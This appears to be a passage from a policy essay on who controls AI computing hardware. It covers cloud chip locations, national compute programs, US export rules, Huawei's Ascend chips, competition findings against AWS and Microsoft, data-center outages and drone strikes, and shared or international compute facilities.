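Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a government can enforce its rules much more easily on machines in its own territory, because other states may contest attempts to enforce them on servers abroad. They counted the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered Nvidia chips in October 2023. Only 30 countries had such a location, and almost half of the locations were in the United States and China. The H100, then the newest chip, was available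 in only two countries, the United States and the Netherlands.

The count is old and leaves out smaller providers and Google's TPUs. It also shows where the machines are rather than who controls them. Indonesia had two such locations, but American or Chinese companies ran both. In a dispute, Indonesian officials could take over the buildings, but the operator's engineers abroad could lock the machines remotely.

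Several governments are paying for their own computing power. In 2024, Canada budgeted C$2 billion (about US$1.4 billion) over five years, and India approved an AI program of about $1.2 billion, with a large share for chips. In 2025, the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

These sums are large for research budgets but small for the AI industry. If Canada spent its whole program on servers at the price in the previous section, it could buy about 40,000 H100s. Five European gigafactories full of Blackwells would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. National programs on this scale could keep public services and universities running if a foreign provider left, but they couldn't replace the computing power that a country's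 companies rent.

Owning chips does not end a country's dependence on the United States, because most of the chips are American designs. A country that owns its chips is protected from losing them, but it will need an American export license, or at least American goodwill, to replace them a few years later.

### Objections to rationing

Foreign governments had this dependence in mind when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The European Commission objected that the rule limited some EU members but not others, and said the United States should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule misguided and predicted it would weaken American competitiveness. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed the rule without proper consultation.

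The objections had some effect, since the Trump administration cited damaged relations when it dropped the rule. Tan expects host countries to object to restrictions on renting too, saying that customer checks lose them revenue and business relationships and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. Southeast Asia has the most to lose, because its colocation market was forecast to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

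Nvidia became less consistent in 2026, when it imposed its own limits on neoclouds' Chinese business. The industry may object less to conditions on foreign buyers than to having someone else set them.

### Could buyers turn to Huawei?

The industry's main practical argument is that buyers who can't get American chips, or find the conditions too onerous, will buy Chinese ones. In an early example, a Malaysian deputy minister said in a May 2025 speech that a national AI program would use Huawei's Ascend chips. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the speech as a justification for repealing the Diffusion Rule. Fortune (2025) reports that the minister's office soon withdrew the remarks and that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

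By 2026 the interest was more serious. In June, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported on Huawei's plans for that region. In September, Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for its national AI projects, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026). It would have been the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei reportedly attracted Malaysia with steep discounts during a worldwide memory shortage. At the time, Malaysia could still import Nvidia chips without the license that the November rule now requires, so this case is better evidence that buyers respond to price than that restrictions drive them away.

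The larger obstacle is that Huawei has few chips to spare. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plan to expand fully abroad, though it supplied limited volumes to some countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei has raised that model's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

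In an argument for keeping export controls, the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, which it described as very aggressive. Later estimates are close to the 2025 figure but lower for 2026, at 1.6 million.

If Huawei exported a tenth of those 1.6 million chips, its exports would be about 0.3% of Nvidia's output for the year, too little to affect Nvidia's position in the world market. But if those 160,000 chips were Ascend 950s, which have about half the H100's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, they would equal 80,000 H100s. That is more than the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have let all ordinary buyers in India import. So Huawei can't replace Nvidia abroad, but it could supply one or two governments that Beijing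 particularly wants to win over. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly warned Congress in June 2025 that China's small output should be little comfort because of its global ambitions, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

Huawei's best chip planned for 2029 would have less than half the 8-bit speed of the Nvidia chip due at the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's comparison of the companies' plans. Huawei makes up for the slower speed by linking more chips, which uses more electricity, so its systems appeal least to buyers who can still get Nvidia's.

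Huawei also began renting its Ascend 950 clusters to overseas cloud customers on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting suits a company that is short of chips, because the same chips can serve a bank in Brazil one month and a ministry in Egypt the next. Renting also gives the Chinese government the kind of leverage over foreign users that the US government has through American clouds.

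Even modest exports would create a gap in tracking, because BIS and Nvidia have no sales records for Huawei chips.

### What competition authorities found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in July 2025 that American cloud companies don't compete hard, which limits the choice of customers who rent only from them. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40% of the market for rented computing infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area. Google was third with 5 to 10%. Microsoft and AWS had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

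Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. One reason is egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving their data out. Another is that each cloud has its own tools, so customers have to rewrite software and retrain staff to switch. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that if weak competition raised prices by 5%, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

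These figures cover cloud services in general, most of which don't involve AI chips. The CMA found that renting out AI chips had not yet had much effect on competition in the wider market, partly because few companies, mainly AI developers, rented them. A start-up that rents 64 H100s can also choose among dozens of neoclouds, though some may have none available. So the findings don't measure the market for AI chips, but they are a warning about what happens once customers have years of data and software with one provider.

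But AI may be strengthening the leaders. In 2025 the CMA thought AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor. The Commission's preliminary view was that both should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, even though their cloud services fall below the law's numerical thresholds. AWS had 30% of the European market and Microsoft 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. As of November 30, 2026, the Commission was due to make a final decision within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous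 Big Tech gatekeeper*.

The partnerships tie AI developers to cloud owners financially as well as technically. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examines Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion). The deals required the developers to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. To varying degrees, they also gave the investors a share of revenue, a say in certain decisions, and access to confidential information about models and customers, which an investor could use to build competing products.

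Smaller customers can also lose out. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs quotes a document from the FTC study in which a cloud company's employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips and hoarding them.

The FTC staff drew no conclusion about whether the deals were illegal, and their information mostly ends in September 2024. Anthropic has since rented a whole data center from xAI, so a developer isn't necessarily limited to its investor's cloud. Courts haven't settled whether such deals are legal. Dreid (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* that a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim over Microsoft's exclusive cloud arrangement with OpenAI but refused to send the users' other claims to arbitration.

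### Does oversight strengthen the companies it covers?

Barnett's recommendation would send these companies more customers. Small owners outside the named companies hold at most about 2 million H100-equivalents. If they had all rented that capacity from the five hyperscalers instead, the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been 81%, not 71%. The new customers also couldn't threaten to buy their own chips, which is one of the few ways a customer can resist a price increase.

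Governments, already big customers of the cloud companies, would also come to depend on them for information about AI developers and for the means to stop those developers. Tech Policy Press reports that small cloud providers told the CMA that public contracts favored the largest companies, and that some said those companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. A regulator may hesitate to impose a serious penalty on Amazon if it needs the company's help to watch Amazon's customers and the country's ministries run on Amazon's servers.

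Reliance on a few cloud owners can also give governments more political power. If nearly everyone rents from five companies, a government that can give those companies secret orders could cut off computing power to a newspaper, an opposition party or a critical research group. Scattering chips among thousands of owners makes this abuse harder, but for the same reason it makes the chips harder to track. The danger would be smaller if a court had to approve each disconnection, and if the inspectors who count the chips had no power to switch them off.

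Supporters of consolidation can reply that regulators find it easier to deal with a few large firms. British experience partly supports this. In March 2026, the CMA reported in *Actions on cloud and business software* that Microsoft and AWS had promised to drop egress fees for customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's. By October, according to the CMA, both companies had removed the switching fees and begun connecting their data centers with Google's. Negotiating the same changes with many small providers would have been much harder.

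But the promises aren't binding, and they came three years after the investigation began, according to Tech Policy Press. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI compute would grow more than 15-fold in three years. The CMA said in October that barriers remained and that it might still open a formal investigation. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*, Microsoft welcomed what it called an acknowledgement that its position in cloud didn't justify one of the CMA's formal designations.

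Having few firms to regulate helps a government most when those firms are in its own country. The EU's Digital Markets Act has angered President Trump and complicated trade talks, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, even though its fines so far have been modest for such large companies, the largest totaling €890 million for Google. The US government can regulate AWS without that problem, but for the EU, Brazil or Malaysia, a dispute with one American company may turn into a dispute with the United States.

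### Outages, fires and drones

When many people depend on the same computers, one failure affects them all. In October 2025, a software fault at AWS in Northern Virginia disrupted apps, banks and airlines around the world for much of a day. Nine days later, a faulty settings change brought down many of Microsoft's cloud services. Both failures spread because many customers relied on the same operator's software, and neither damaged any chips. Housing several independent operators in one building therefore wouldn't have made either failure worse.

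On March 1, 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near another in Bahrain damaged equipment there, according to Fortune (2026). The buildings suffered structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services were down in the region. The Stack reports that the outage affected banks and other financial institutions. AWS warned that recovery would take a long time because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

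AWS had prepared for accidents by dividing each region into separate groups of data centers, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. Its UAE region has three such groups, and customers reported outages in two of them. A deliberate attacker can hit several sites on the same day, which rarely happens by accident.

Features such as cooling towers and power lines help inspectors find a large data center, but they also help an enemy find it. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, destroying one of ten large sites would remove 10% of the country's AI computing power, and about $3.6 billion worth of chips if they were H100s. Destroying the premises of a small owner with 100 chips would remove 0.01% of the computing power.

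Large sites are better protected against most other dangers because they can afford guards, security engineers and backup power. This protection matters more from day to day than the risk from drones, since theft and hacking are much more likely than a drone attack. Small sites mostly escape attention, but a determined spy may find it easy to get into a university's server room. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good protection either. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center took more than 600 public services offline and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

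Governments can choose to have more than the minimum number of sites. If the country with a million chips used 20 sites of 50,000 instead of ten of 100,000, inspectors would have ten more buildings to visit, but an attack on one would disable half as much computing power. Spreading the sites across distant regions would help further. Interruptions also harm some users more than others. A developer can resume training from its last saved copy, while a payment system or a hospital needs a second provider that is ready to take over at once. Egress fees and incompatible tools make a second provider harder to use, which is why the CMA treats them as a threat to resilience as well as to competition.

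### Keeping chips together without giving one company control

Because consolidation depends only on where the chips are, governments could change who owns the buildings, runs the machines and decides on access.

Public ownership would keep profits and decisions about access out of private hands. A government that rented out its own chips cheaply, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, could also publish its reasons for refusing any customer. But it would be supervising itself, which would increase the worry about critics being cut off. A public operator would need an independent board and an outside inspector, and customers would still need other providers.

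Several operators could instead share one site. For example, a public landlord could house 100,000 chips in one building, with 25,000 owned by each of four competing cloud companies. Inspectors would count all the chips in one visit, and customers could compare four offers. Data moving between companies would only have to cross a hall, so the landlord could ban egress fees within the building at little cost to anyone. A software fault at one company would leave the other three running.

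The landlord could still cut off everyone's electricity, so the leases would have to say who may order a shutoff. The connections that make switching easy could also let somebody combine the four clusters for a single training run, so inspectors would need to check how much data the links can carry as well as count the chips. All four companies would also share the risk of a fire or drone attack.

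An international facility could reassure countries that don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies. Europe already has small ones, such as LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, that belongs to the EU's EuroHPC program. The program and a group of countries led by Finland paid for LUMI, and each country gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. LUMI opened with about 12,000 AMD chips, equivalent to some 4,600 H100s. Sharing on this model has worked for science, but nobody has tried it at the scale of a frontier developer.

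Nuclear fuel reserves offer a model for protecting countries from being cut off from cloud computing. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a member that accepts inspections can buy from it if a political dispute interrupts its normal supply. An international body could similarly keep computing power for countries that accept limits on their own chips and then lose access to a commercial cloud. Members would have to keep paying for new chips, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium can be stored for decades. They could recover part of the cost by renting the reserve to scientists until a member needed it.

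The host country could seize such a facility, so members might want two or three sites in different parts of the world. They would also need American export licenses for the chips, at least while the best chips are American designs.
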